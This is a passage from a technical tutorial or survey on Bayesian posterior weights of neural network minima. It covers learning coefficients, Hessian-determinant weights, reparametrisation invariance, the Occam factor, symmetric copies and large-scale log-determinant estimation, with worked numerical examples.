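where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 when f₁ is the truth and 1/16 when f₂ is, because the output barely changes as w moves away from zero. The model therefore devotes far more volume to the lookup table. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that real networks behave differently, but they leave that as a question for future work.

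#### Exact values

Exact learning coefficients are available for only a few kinds of network. For polynomial networks, Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves that under a regularity condition λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the network's symmetry group, with m = 1. The ab = 1 example fits this formula, since it has two parameters, a one-dimensional symmetry group (multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by it), and λ = ½.

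*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) shows that finitely many coordinate changes are enough to compute the learning coefficient for any polynomial loss with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near every point. ReLU is not analytic, but Miki Aoyagi has derived learning coefficients for it.

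### Estimating learning coefficients in networks

For other networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling. The earlier formula for the average loss near a nondegenerate minimum, L + d/(2β), becomes approximately L + λ/β in general. Therefore

λ ≈ β · (average loss near w* − L(w*))

Lau and colleagues start SGLD at the trained parameters w* and add a penalty of (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² to the exponent to keep it near w*. They set β = n/ln n and average the loss over the SGLD steps. The estimates were accurate when checked against Aoyagi's exact formula for deep linear networks, in models with up to 100 million parameters.

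A direction with curvature h should contribute ½ to λ, but the penalty reduces this to ½ · βh/(βh + γ). With n = 50,000, β is about 4,600, so if γ = 100, a direction with curvature 0.001 contributes only 0.02. The estimator therefore counts weakly curved directions as flat, and its result depends on γ.

#### A test on language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check on such estimates in large models, where the true coefficients are unknown. They used Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, which have saved checkpoints from throughout training. They reasoned that a more degenerate minimum has a larger region of low loss, so its parameters should tolerate coarser rounding.

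For each checkpoint, they rounded every parameter to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, choosing the range of values that increased the loss least. They then recorded the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. They also estimated λ with a variant of SGLD that adapts its step size to each parameter. Checkpoints with higher estimated λ needed more values, and the relationship between the two measurements was close to linear over a large range of checkpoints, with R² = 0.98 for the models in the main comparison.

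This is good evidence that the estimator measures a real property of the network, but weaker evidence that this property is λ. Both quantities rise during training, so any other quantity that rises steadily would also correlate with them. The fits leave out some checkpoints. The theory concerns the limit of small loss increases, and an increase of 0.5 is large for a language model. The theory predicts that λ is linear in the number of bits per parameter, which is the logarithm of the number of values, whereas Urdshals and colleagues describe the relationship as linear in both the number of bits and the number of values. The main limitations they name are sensitivity to the sampler's settings and a likely gap between estimated and true values.

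#### Reliability at scale

Later work has had difficulty keeping the sampler local. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports 49,588 SGLD measurements on a model's components, on the full model and at many checkpoints. The chains moved the weights well beyond the intended neighbourhood, so the paper treats the results as responses to a sizeable disturbance rather than as local measurements. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* adds that SGLD is not guaranteed to have converged, and that convergence is hard to check without known values to compare against.

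Each estimate also takes a lot of compute. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) used 4,400 forward and backward passes per estimate to compare small networks before and after they learned to generalise. The difference in estimated λ was clear on one task but only marginally significant on the other (p ≈ 0.05). Measures that needed less compute separated the two stages clearly on both tasks.

Computing posterior odds requires much more accurate estimates of λ than comparisons of this kind. If two minima have λ near 1,000 and each estimate is off by 1%, the difference between them could be wrong by up to 20. At β = 10,000, an error of 20 changes the log odds by 184 nats, which is a factor of about 10^80 in the odds.

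## Accounting for the prior, symmetries and coordinates

A neural network can compute the same function at two parameter settings where the loss has very different Hessians, so curvature alone cannot show that a solution is good. The small network from the previous section, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, computes the same function at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1), but the loss is about 50 times more sharply curved at the second point.

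### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* against the popular idea that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. Multiplying the first-layer weights of a ReLU network by a positive number α and dividing the second-layer weights by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the second derivatives of the loss are divided by α² for the first-layer weights and multiplied by α² for the second-layer weights. With α = 0.01, a first-layer curvature of 1 becomes 10,000.

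Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, are arbitrarily large. They suspect that rescaling could make most of the positive eigenvalues large at once in deep networks with narrow layers.

Measuring the volume of low loss directly doesn't help either. Take a small box of low-loss settings in a network with n₁ first-layer and n₂ second-layer weights. Rescaling multiplies the volume of the box by α^(n₁−n₂), which can grow without limit unless n₁ = n₂. If n₁ = n₂, the volume stays the same, but repeated rescaling produces infinitely many boxes that don't overlap. Either way the connected region of low loss has infinite volume, so by this measure all minima are equally flat. (A prior that integrates to one removes the infinity, because no region can then have a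 probability above one.)

Dinh and colleagues' second, more general argument is that the choice of coordinates for a model is arbitrary, and a smooth change of coordinates can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp without affecting any prediction. They accept that, among minima found in practice, those that generalise well tend to be flatter, but conclude that flatness means nothing until someone specifies the parametrisation.

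The arguments from rescaling and from changing coordinates need different answers. Rescaling the weights leads to a different point in the same coordinates, where the posterior density may be different. The relevant quantity for the function is its total mass over all the points that compute it. For continuous rescaling, this is an integral along a surface, or along a curve in the case of ab = 1. A change of coordinates only relabels the points, so it can't change how much probability lies near any of them.

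### Why the determinant weight is invariant

Suppose w = g(v), where g is smooth and one-to-one, and let J be its Jacobian at the minimum, the table of first derivatives of w with respect to v. J must be invertible. In the new coordinates the loss is L(g(v)). Differentiating it twice gives JᵀHJ plus a term proportional to the slope of L, which is zero at a minimum. So

det(H_new) = det(JᵀHJ) = det(J)² · det(H)

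The prior changes too. A small region of volume δ in the new coordinates has volume |det(J)| · δ in the old ones. It must contain the same probability in both, so the new density is |det(J)| times the old one. The determinant weight is then

prior · |det(J)| / √(det(J)² · det(H)) = prior / √det(H)

which is what it was before.

For example, let w = 10v, with curvature H = 100 in w and a uniform prior on w between 0 and 5. The prior density is 0.2, so the weight is 0.2/√100 = 0.02. In terms of v, the prior is uniform between 0 and 0.5 with density 2, and the curvature is 10² × 100 = 10,000. The weight is again 2/√10,000 = 0.02.

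The proof does not cover weight normalisation, a common technique that replaces a weight vector w with s · u/‖u‖, where s is a scale and u is a vector of any length. This adds a parameter, and the length of u has no effect on w, so the new Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, calculated the Laplace approximation to a network's log evidence before and after this change, without correcting for it. The estimate fell from −212.7 to −227.1, which reduces the estimated evidence by a factor of about 1.8 million, although the network computed the same function and had the same loss.

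### When the prior is missing

The cancellation requires both factors. If a result uses det(H) alone, the proof guarantees its invariance only under linear changes of coordinates. Such a change has the same J everywhere, so it multiplies every determinant by the same number and preserves their ratios.

Rescaling a parameter leaves the ratio of two Hessian determinants unchanged, but it can change which Hessian has the larger top eigenvalue. Two Hessians from the earlier table, (16, 0; 0, 1) and (5, 0; 0, 5), have determinants 16 and 25. If we measure the first parameter in units a quarter of the size, they become (1, 0; 0, 1) and (0.3125, 0; 0, 5). The second determinant is still 1.56 times the first, but the largest eigenvalues change from 16 and 5 to 1 and 5, so the second minimum is now the sharper one by that measure.

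Under a nonlinear change of coordinates, J can differ between minima. Suppose a loss has equally deep minima at w = 1 and w = 10, both with curvature 1. Under a flat prior on w (over some bounded range), each gets half the probability. Now let v = ln(w), a change often used for parameters that must be positive, such as variances. J equals w, so the curvatures become 1 and 100. Calculating the weights in v without transforming the prior gives 91% and 9%. The correct prior density in v is ten times higher at the second minimum, which makes the weights equal again.

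Someone could also deliberately choose a flat prior on v, which is proportional to 1/w in the original coordinates. The 91% and 9% would then be correct for that prior. Specifying a flat prior therefore requires specifying the coordinates, including in every example above that assumed a flat prior.

Kristiadi and colleagues propose to make flatness invariant by dividing out a metric, a matrix G that defines distance around each point. If G changes along with the coordinates, the determinant of G⁻¹H stays the same. In the example, a metric equal to 1 in w becomes w² in v, and the corrected curvatures are 1 and 100/100 = 1. But they allow any metric, and one that equals 1 in v instead gives 1 and 100 in both coordinate systems, so the result now depends on an arbitrary choice of metric instead of coordinates. The determinant weight doesn't require a metric, because the prior already determines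 how much each region counts.

Jeffreys' prior removes the preference for flat minima. It is proportional to √det(F), where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how quickly the model's predicted distribution changes with the parameters. In *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, Balasubramanian interprets this prior as uniform over the distributions that a model can represent, rather than over its parameters. With log-loss, F equals the Hessian of the population risk at any minimum that reproduces the true distribution, so the determinants cancel and all isolated minima of this kind get equal weight.

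The earlier model that predicts w³ − w is an example of this. Under a flat prior, its minima at 0, 1 and −1 had shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. If squared error is treated as the log-loss of a Gaussian, Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |3w² − 1|. This is twice as large at 1 and −1 as at 0, which exactly offsets their greater curvature, so each minimum gets a third.

### The evidence and the Occam factor

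The same quantity has a second use, in comparing whole models. If a model has a single nondegenerate minimum w*, its evidence is the unnormalised mass M from earlier with β = n:

evidence ≈ exp(−nL(w*)) · [prior(w*) · (2π/n)^(d/2) · det(H)^(−1/2)]

The first factor is the likelihood at the best fit. David MacKay popularised the name "Occam factor" for the part in brackets, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) describes it as the posterior's volume divided by the prior's, or the factor by which the range of plausible parameters collapses when the data arrive. Intuitively, the invariance holds because a change of units scales both volumes equally.

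In the urn example, one model fixes the proportion of white tickets at w = 0.5, and another treats w as unknown with a flat prior. If 60 of 100 draws are white, the second model's best fit, w = 0.6, makes the data 7.5 times as probable as w = 0.5 does. But its Occam factor is √(2π/100) · √0.24 ≈ 0.12, because the data rule out most values of w. Multiplying the two gives an evidence ratio of 0.92, so the models are almost even. If 50 draws are white, both models fit equally well at best, and the evidence favours the simpler one by 8 to 1.

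The factor (2π/n)^(d/2) cancels when we compare minima of the same model, but not when models differ in their number of parameters. Each additional parameter lowers the log evidence by about ½ ln(n) nats, plus terms that depend on its prior and curvature. MacKay gives a discrete example with an extreme penalty. The numbers −1, 3, 7, 11 fit both the rule "add 4" and a cubic formula with fractional coefficients. Under reasonable priors for the unknown numbers in each rule, the evidence for arithmetic progressions is about forty million times the evidence for the cubic rule.

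Large models can still predict well despite this penalty. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) argues that heavily parameterised Bayesian models can have low risk even though the evidence shifts probability towards simpler ones, and attributes this low risk to the prior on the parameters within each model.

An early test on networks also showed how much the prior matters. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay trained a hundred networks of varying complexity on one interpolation problem and found that the evidence correlated very closely with the test error. The correlation was much poorer when all the weights had to share a single decay rate, which amounts to a poorly chosen prior. MacKay treats two models with the same parameters but different priors as different models. He acknowledged that no theory yet connected evidence to generalisation.

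#### Approximations that depend on coordinates

The evidence is an integral, so it is the same in all coordinates, but an approximation to it may depend on the coordinates. Many implementations centre the Gaussian at the peak of the posterior density rather than at the minimum of the loss, and this peak moves under a nonlinear change of coordinates.

Take the loss w − ln(w), which has its minimum at w = 1, and the prior exp(−w) for positive w. At β = 1, the posterior density peaks at w = 0.5, but in the coordinate ln(w) it peaks at w = 1. Laplace approximations around these peaks underestimate the evidence by 7.8% and 4.0%, respectively. At β = 10 the errors fall to 0.83% and 0.75%, and the disagreement fades as the posterior narrows. The determinant formula gives the same answer in both coordinates because it always uses the minimum of the loss, but at β = 10 it is 4% too high. Dependence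 on coordinates can be a more serious problem in large networks. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) notes that it can make Laplace approximations unstable.

### Smith and Le's experiments

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the Bayesian evidence to answer Dinh and colleagues. For a Gaussian prior equivalent to weight decay of strength λ, the log of the Occam factor is −½ Σ ln(λ_i/λ), where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the summed loss, including weight decay. Smith and Le point out that rescaling the parameters changes the model unless λ is rescaled too. When both are rescaled, the ratios λ_i/λ stay the same.

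This argument is correct and is a special case of the coordinate argument above. It does not resolve the objection about rescaling under a fixed prior, where (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are points with different densities under the same posterior.

Deep networks that generalise well can also memorise random labels, which was a puzzle at the time. In their first experiment, Smith and Le reproduced this with logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. The model had 784 weights and a bias. With weak regularisation, it fitted both the true labels and random ones perfectly.

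They then compared the classifier's evidence, calculated from the training images alone, with that of a null model that gives both digits probability ½. With random labels, the null model had higher evidence at every strength of weight decay. With the true labels, the classifier had higher evidence over a range of strengths, and its evidence was highest at about the strength that gave the lowest log-loss on 10,000 test images.

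This supports using the evidence to choose between priors, but it does not test whether the determinant is useful for choosing between minima, because the regularised loss of a linear classifier has only one minimum.

The second experiment did use a network with many minima. Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden ReLU units on 1,000 images with SGD. Batches of 30 gave better test accuracy than full batches, and the best batch size was proportional to the learning rate. Smith and Le proposed that the noise from small batches drives training towards minima with high evidence, but they could not calculate the evidence of these minima, so the experiment only suggests this link. They also trained the network without weight decay, so λ was zero and their formula for the Occam factor does not apply. When they added weight decay, the advantage of small batches shrank considerably.

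An appendix to the paper splits a model's evidence into contributions from its separate minima, as the earlier derivation of the determinant weights did for Z(β).

### Counting symmetric copies

Many minima may compute the same function, and each contribution counts only one of them. With K units in one hidden layer, the swaps described earlier give K! orderings of the same solution. In tanh networks, we can also reverse the signs of a unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it without changing the function, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). We can do this independently for each unit, so a typical solution has 2^K · K! copies.

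Sign flips and swaps both leave the Hessian determinant unchanged, because |det(J)| = 1 for each. If the prior has the same symmetry, as does a Gaussian centred at zero with one variance for all weights, the function's total mass is therefore 2^K · K! times the mass of one copy.

| Hidden tanh units | Copies of a typical solution | Addition to log mass, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.7 billion | 22 |
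| 100 | about 10^188 | 433 |

The first row matches the eight posterior peaks of the two-unit network that Egéa and colleagues used. With several hidden layers, the total count is the product of the counts for each layer.

If the prior differs between units, the copies have different masses. Their determinants are still equal, so the function's total weight is det(H)^(−1/2) times the sum of the prior densities at all the copies.

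The copies are redundant for prediction because they all give the same outputs. The online explainer *Bayesian Neural Networks* points out that a Laplace approximation is centred on just one of them. But an estimate of the evidence that uses only that copy is too low by a factor equal to the number of copies. This error would distort comparisons between networks of different widths. By the table, it would put a network with 100 hidden units at a disadvantage of 411 nats against one with ten.

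When comparing solutions within a single network, the number of symmetric copies usually cancels because most solutions have the same number. Solutions that some of the symmetries leave unchanged have fewer copies. For example, swapping two identical units, or flipping the signs of a unit whose weights are all zero, gives the same point rather than a new copy.

Suppose a tanh network with ten hidden units and weight decay has two isolated minima of equal depth. One uses ten distinct units, and the other uses five and sets all the weights of the rest to zero. The first has 2^10 · 10! symmetric copies, and the second has 2^5 · 10!/5!, which is 3,840 times fewer. If every copy had the same determinant weight, the function that uses all ten units would have 3,840 times as much posterior probability. For the two functions to be equally probable, the determinant at the minimum with five active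 units would have to be about 15 million times smaller than at the other.

Continuous symmetries, such as the rescaling of ReLU weights, produce infinitely many copies of a minimum. *Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) describes the connected surfaces of near-optimal solutions that result from this redundancy. For such a surface, an integral over it replaces the sum over copies.

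## Estimating the determinant for a neural network

The Hessian was given in the examples so far. For a network with a million parameters, it has 10^12 entries, which take up 4 terabytes in 32-bit precision. Most of its eigenvalues are usually close to zero. Its determinant has to be approximated, and the errors can easily exceed the difference between the determinants at two minima.

With a Gaussian prior centred at zero, whose precision (one over its variance) is τ, the log weight of a trained network w* is

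log weight = −βL(w*) − (τ/2)‖w*‖² − ½ ln det(H + (τ/β) I) + constant

The constant is the same for all minima of one model. The procedure for comparing two minima is:

1. Train each network to a minimum of the loss plus the prior's penalty, (τ/2β)‖w‖².
2. Confirm that the gradient of this sum is small.
3. Choose a curvature matrix to use in place of H.
4. Estimate the log-determinant.
5. Add the loss and prior terms.
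6. Subtract one log weight from the other to get the log odds.

How small the gradient must be depends on the curvature. If the slope is g along a direction with curvature h, the minimum along that direction is g²/(2h) below the current loss, so the log weight is off by βg²/(2h). With β = 50,000, a slope of 0.001 and a curvature of 0.0001, the error is 250 nats. A gradient that looks negligible during training can therefore cause a large error in a flat direction.

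### Choosing the curvature matrix

Using the full Hessian introduces no approximation error, but calculating its determinant exactly takes about d³/3 operations. The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues if training stopped short of a minimum. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) therefore replaces it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues.

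For squared error, the Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first term of the Hessian derived earlier, the average of ∇r_i ∇r_iᵀ, and drops the term that contains the residuals r_i. It is exact at a perfect fit, and elsewhere its error can have either sign. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, point out that with a suitable prior it gives a valid Gaussian at any parameter setting, which is convenient because deep learning rarely reaches an exact minimum. However, it can make a saddle point look like an extremely flat minimum. In the small network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the origin is a saddle where the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, but the Gauss-Newton matrix is zero.

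When a network has more parameters than training outputs, an identity makes the Gauss-Newton determinant much faster to compute. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, use it to replace the d-by-d determinant with that of a smaller matrix, which has one row for each output on each training example. With one training example, ∇r = (3, 4) and τ = β = 1, the two-by-two matrix is (10, 12; 12, 17), with determinant 170 − 144 = 26. The one-by-one version is 1 + 3² + 4², which is also 26. For CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes, the smaller matrix has 500,000 rows however large the network is.

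Immer and colleagues also consider the empirical Fisher matrix, which uses the gradient of each example's loss. It takes less computation, by a factor of about the number of outputs. But under squared error those gradients are zero at a perfect fit, so the matrix is zero too, even where the true curvature is large.

Larger problems need more drastic simplifications. A Kronecker-factored approximation ignores interactions between layers and represents each layer's curvature by two small matrices, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices replace a block with 10^12 entries. If their eigenvalues are q_i and w_j, the layer's determinant is the product of (q_i w_j + τ) over all i and j, where τ is the prior's curvature. A diagonal approximation keeps only one number per parameter.

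If the Hessian's eigenvalues are all positive, deleting interactions by setting off-diagonal entries or blocks to zero can only raise the determinant. The earlier Hessian (5, 3; 3, 5) has determinant 16, but its diagonal gives 25. Diagonal approximations therefore make minima look too sharp. The Kronecker factors add a second error within each layer, which can raise or lower the estimate.

Low-rank approximations have the opposite bias. They make minima look too flat, because they keep only the steepest directions and leave the rest with only the prior's curvature. Edeling and Coveney tested one on a network with about a million weights. With a small β that did not grow with the number of examples, three directions were enough for the 90% prediction intervals to cover 90% of held-out data. At the standard Bayesian β, the intervals covered only about 60% even with 50 directions. Their test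 concerns predictions, but the number of directions that matter for the determinant also grows with β, because a direction with curvature λ lowers the log weight by ½ ln(1 + βλ/τ).

Immer and colleagues compared about 40 architectures per dataset and found that those with higher estimated evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. The approximations therefore keep some useful information about large differences between models, but two minima of the same network may differ much less.

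### Estimating the log-determinant

The log-determinant of H equals the trace of the matrix logarithm ln(H). Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates this trace without ever forming H:

1. Draw a random vector v whose entries are 1 or −1. The average of vᵀ ln(H) v over many such vectors, called probes, is the trace.
2. Multiply v by H repeatedly, say 100 times. Automatic differentiation computes each product Hv without storing H.
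3. The Lanczos algorithm turns these products into a 100-by-100 matrix. Its eigenvalues and eigenvectors give a weighted sum of logarithms that approximates vᵀ ln(H) v.
4. Repeat with new probes and average.

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) scaled the method up to large networks in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*. One probe for ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset took about half as long as training the network. Their estimates closely matched the exact results on a network with 15,910 parameters, but these were estimates of a histogram of eigenvalues blurred by about 0.003. That blurring hides the difference between eigenvalues of 0.0001 and 0.000001, yet the log weight changes by 2.3 nats for every eigenvalue that moves from one to the other.

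The probes also add noise. If the logarithms of a million eigenvalues have a standard deviation of 5, one probe gives the log weight a standard error of up to about 3,500 nats, and 100 probes reduce it to about 350. Using the same probes at both minima helps only if the two matrices are similar.

#### Recent estimators

Mbingui, Tambue and Karambal (*A Range-Deflated Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature Method for Large-Scale Log-Determinant Estimation*, 2026) reduce the noise by treating the dominant directions separately. They find these directions by multiplying the matrix by a block of random vectors, evaluate their contribution without random probes, and use probes only for the remainder. Their method builds on Hutch++, which lowers the number of matrix-vector products needed for a relative error of ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. It finds the directions with less computation than Hutch++,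 and it substantially reduced computing time on large sparse matrices.

But comparing minima requires a small absolute error. If the log-determinant is 10 million, an error of 1 nat in the log weight is a relative error ε of 2 × 10^(−7), so 1/ε is 5 million. If the matrix has a million rows, multiplying it by each basis vector would take fewer products and give the whole matrix.

Sao (2026), in *What Trace Powers Reveal About Log-Determinants*, explains why small eigenvalues make the log-determinant hard to estimate. Some estimators use the traces of H, H², H³ and so on, which small eigenvalues barely affect. A matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 0.001 has trace 1.001, and one with eigenvalues 1 and 0.000001 has trace 1.000001, but their log-determinants are −6.9 and −13.8. Sao proves that no continuous estimator based on finitely many such traces is accurate for all matrices. A known lower limit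 on the eigenvalues makes guaranteed bounds on the log-determinant possible. The prior provides this limit, because every eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix plus (τ/β)I is at least τ/β.

In *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) tested determinant estimators on the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products of the gradients of a network's outputs. This kernel is the smaller matrix from the Gauss-Newton identity, without the prior and noise terms. For the image classifier ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, it has 500,000 rows.

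| Method | Relative error | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Lanczos quadrature, 100 steps and 104 probes | 55% | 1.8 days | $83 |
| Block-by-block factorisation (MEMDET) | benchmark | 8.8 days | $364 |
| Extrapolation from 5,000 images (FLODANCE) | 0.02% | 1.5 hours | $4 |

Each image added to the dataset multiplies the determinant by a factor that falls roughly as a power of the number of images, so Ameli and colleagues fit this power law to a small part of the matrix and extrapolate to the rest.

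The benchmark also has rounding errors, because 64-bit arithmetic was infeasible at that size. In a smaller test with ResNet9 and 1,000 images, switching from 64 to 32 bits changed the log-determinant by about 2,800, enough to change a log weight by 1,400 nats. The evidence calculation is less sensitive to these errors because it adds the identity matrix to a scaled kernel, which keeps every eigenvalue at one or above. But adding the identity would also make the power law level off, and the extrapolation would need to account for that.

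### Negative eigenvalues and damping

Ghorbani and colleagues found that large negative Hessian eigenvalues dominate at the start of training but disappear within the first 1% of steps. If any negative eigenvalues remain with magnitudes above the estimator's error, the network is not at a minimum and needs more training. Dropping these eigenvalues or taking their absolute values does not give a posterior weight.

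*Stochastic trace estimation for parameter-dependent matrices applied to spectral density approximation* (2025) reports that the Hessian eigenvalues of a network with 6,782 parameters gradually approach zero during training. A common remedy for near-zero eigenvalues is damping, which adds a small number δ to every eigenvalue. The correct δ is τ/β, the prior's contribution. Any other value implicitly changes the prior, and Immer and colleagues avoid further damping because it would distort the estimate.

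The distortion can reverse the comparison between two minima. Suppose minima A and B of a model with 1,000 parameters have equal loss and prior density. A has 100 eigenvalues of 1 and 900 of 0.0001, and B has 100 eigenvalues of 10 and 900 of 0.00005.

| δ | Log odds of B over A, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 197 |
| 0.00001 | 158 |
| 0.0001 | 14 |
| 0.001 | −94 |
| 0.01 | −112 |

B is flatter than A in the 900 weakly curved directions and steeper in the other 100. Damping with a large enough δ erases the differences in the weakly curved directions, so the comparison depends only on the 100 steep ones. With τ = 1 and β = 10,000, the correct δ is 0.0001 and B is the more probable minimum. A researcher who set δ to 0.001 for numerical stability would conclude that A is more probable, by odds of about 10^41 to 1.

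If the zero eigenvalues occur because the minima form a surface, or because the loss rises more slowly than quadratically in some directions, no choice of δ makes the formula correct, and the methods for degenerate minima apply instead.

### The error budget

Take a network with a million parameters and β = 50,000:

| Source of error | Size in one log weight, in nats | Does it cancel between minima? |
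|---|---|---|
| Loss off by 0.0001 | 5 | No |
| Independent 1% errors in the eigenvalues | about 5 | No |
| Slope of 0.001 where the curvature is 0.0001 | 250 | No |
| Noise from 100 probes, as above | up to 350 | Partly, with the same probes and similar matrices |
| Every eigenvalue 1% too high | 4,975 | Yes, if the excess is the same at both |
| Diagonal approximation, parameters in pairs with correlation 0.6 | 112,000 | Only if the correlations match |

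The 4,975 nats are half a million times ln(1.01). A real 1% difference in curvature between two minima would have the same effect, so detecting one requires the biases at the two minima to match to well within 1%. In the last row, the bias is very large but cancels if both minima have the same correlations. If the correlation is 0.61 at one of them, about 4,800 nats remain.

Using the same data, curvature matrix, numerical precision and δ at both minima makes their biases more likely to match but does not guarantee it. If the log odds keep the same sign under a different curvature matrix, that is some evidence for the ranking. Odds such as 10 to 1 cannot be resolved at this scale, because that would require a total error well below 2.3 nats.

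### Checking the weights by sampling

We can test the estimated weights of the Gaussian mixture by sampling from the Gaussian at each minimum. The loss and prior give the true posterior density at any point up to a constant, so we can compare it with the Gaussian density at each draw. The average ratio of the unnormalised posterior density to the Gaussian density, counting only draws near the minimum, estimates the true posterior mass around that minimum, up to the same constant.

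The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for importance weights w, shows whether a few draws dominate this average. Four draws with equal weights count as four, but four draws with weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1 count as only 1.06.

Egéa and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the fraction of draws lost in this way shrinks roughly as 1/n for the mixture, where n is their symbol for β. The efficiency of sampling from the prior instead falls as n^(−d/2). With seven parameters (d = 7), a hundredfold increase in n makes it ten million times less efficient.

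They tested this on their tanh network with two hidden units, using 100 noisy observations. They also fixed some of the seven parameters at their true values to create versions with two and four unknowns, whose posteriors have two peaks instead of eight. With 1,000 draws from the mixture, the lost fraction fell as 1/n in all three cases, though it was larger with more unknowns. In the two-parameter case, the effective sample size of 100,000 draws from the prior approached 1 as n grew.

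Egéa and colleagues also ran independent Metropolis–Hastings for a million steps. The correlation between successive states fell as 1/√n, so the chain moved freely between peaks. The fraction of time such a chain spends near each peak directly estimates the peak's share, and it corrects errors in the determinants as long as the chain mixes well.

The method is hard to extend to large networks. Suppose that d = 1,000,000 and β = 50,000, and that the second and third derivatives of the loss are both 1 in each direction. The variance of the log importance weights is then about 8.3, and each effective draw requires roughly 4,000 actual draws. If the second derivatives were 0.1 and the third derivatives were still 1, the variance would be a thousand times larger and sampling would be infeasible. Egéa and colleagues also assume exact Hessians and a complete list of peaks, and they leave open the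 effect of errors in either.

### Measuring the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, avoid the determinant. They measure how far the parameters can move in a straight line from their trained values before the average KL divergence between the original and new outputs exceeds 0.01 nats. They then estimate the probability of the region reachable this way, using the network's initialisation distribution as the prior. If the region were small and exactly ellipsoidal, this probability would be proportional to prior(w*) · det(F)^(−1/2), where w* is the trained parameters and F is the Fisher information.

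The algorithm picks a random direction and uses binary search to find the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. To estimate ordinary volume, it averages r^d over many directions and multiplies by a constant. For a Gaussian prior, it instead integrates the prior density along each direction.

This estimate is correct on average but almost always far too small. A random direction in a million dimensions has a component along every steep axis, so it leaves the region quickly. If half the curvatures are 1 and half are 100, a typical direction behaves as if every curvature were 50.5, their arithmetic mean. The volume depends on their geometric mean, which is 10, so the typical estimate is too small by a factor of about 10^350,000. The probability of exceeding the true volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^(−m), so large overestimates are very unlikely. Scherlis and Belrose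 therefore treat the result as a lower bound and prefer the version of the method that gives the largest value.

To raise the bound, they sample flat directions more often and correct for the uneven sampling. If the region were an ellipsoid, choosing directions with the inverse square root of the Hessian would give the exact volume every time. On a network with 4,810 parameters that classifies handwritten digits, using the full Hessian gave almost no improvement over uniform sampling. Using only its diagonal worked much better, as did using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores.

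Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising. They suggest that the flattest directions at the minimum may be slightly misaligned with those in which the region extends farthest. The full-Hessian version also worked best when they added 0.1 to the square root of each absolute eigenvalue, which blurs the differences among eigenvalues below about 0.01. Whatever the explanation, the result is a reason for caution about the determinant, which depends heavily on the flattest directions.

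For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing an equivalent network at random is one in 10^360,000,000. The estimated volume fell during training, as expected if the network was becoming more complex. It also scaled as the cutoff to the power d/2, as it would for a nondegenerate minimum. This scaling is weak evidence against degeneracy, because steep directions determine most of the measured distances and would produce the same power even if many other directions were completely flat.

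They also trained image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, "poisoning" one by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images, the poison set. The poisoned network still fitted its training data but generalised worse. At the end of training, its estimated volume was smaller than the normal network's, with and without the correction for flat directions. It had been larger for much of training, until around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation and poison sets also diverged strongly from each other.

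Comparing two lower bounds does not settle which volume is larger, since the poisoned network's bound might be looser. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They suggest checking the estimates against thermodynamic integration, which would combine SGLD runs at a sequence of temperatures. This would be much slower but potentially more accurate.

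## Deciding whether a training algorithm follows the weights

The determinant weights describe the Gibbs posterior, but a training run takes a limited number of steps and ends at a single point. Repeated runs end at the minima in proportion to these weights only if the algorithm's long-run distribution is the Gibbs posterior and each run lasts long enough to reach it. Ordinary SGD usually has a different long-run distribution. Langevin sampling is designed to have nearly the right one, but it can take exponentially long to reach it.

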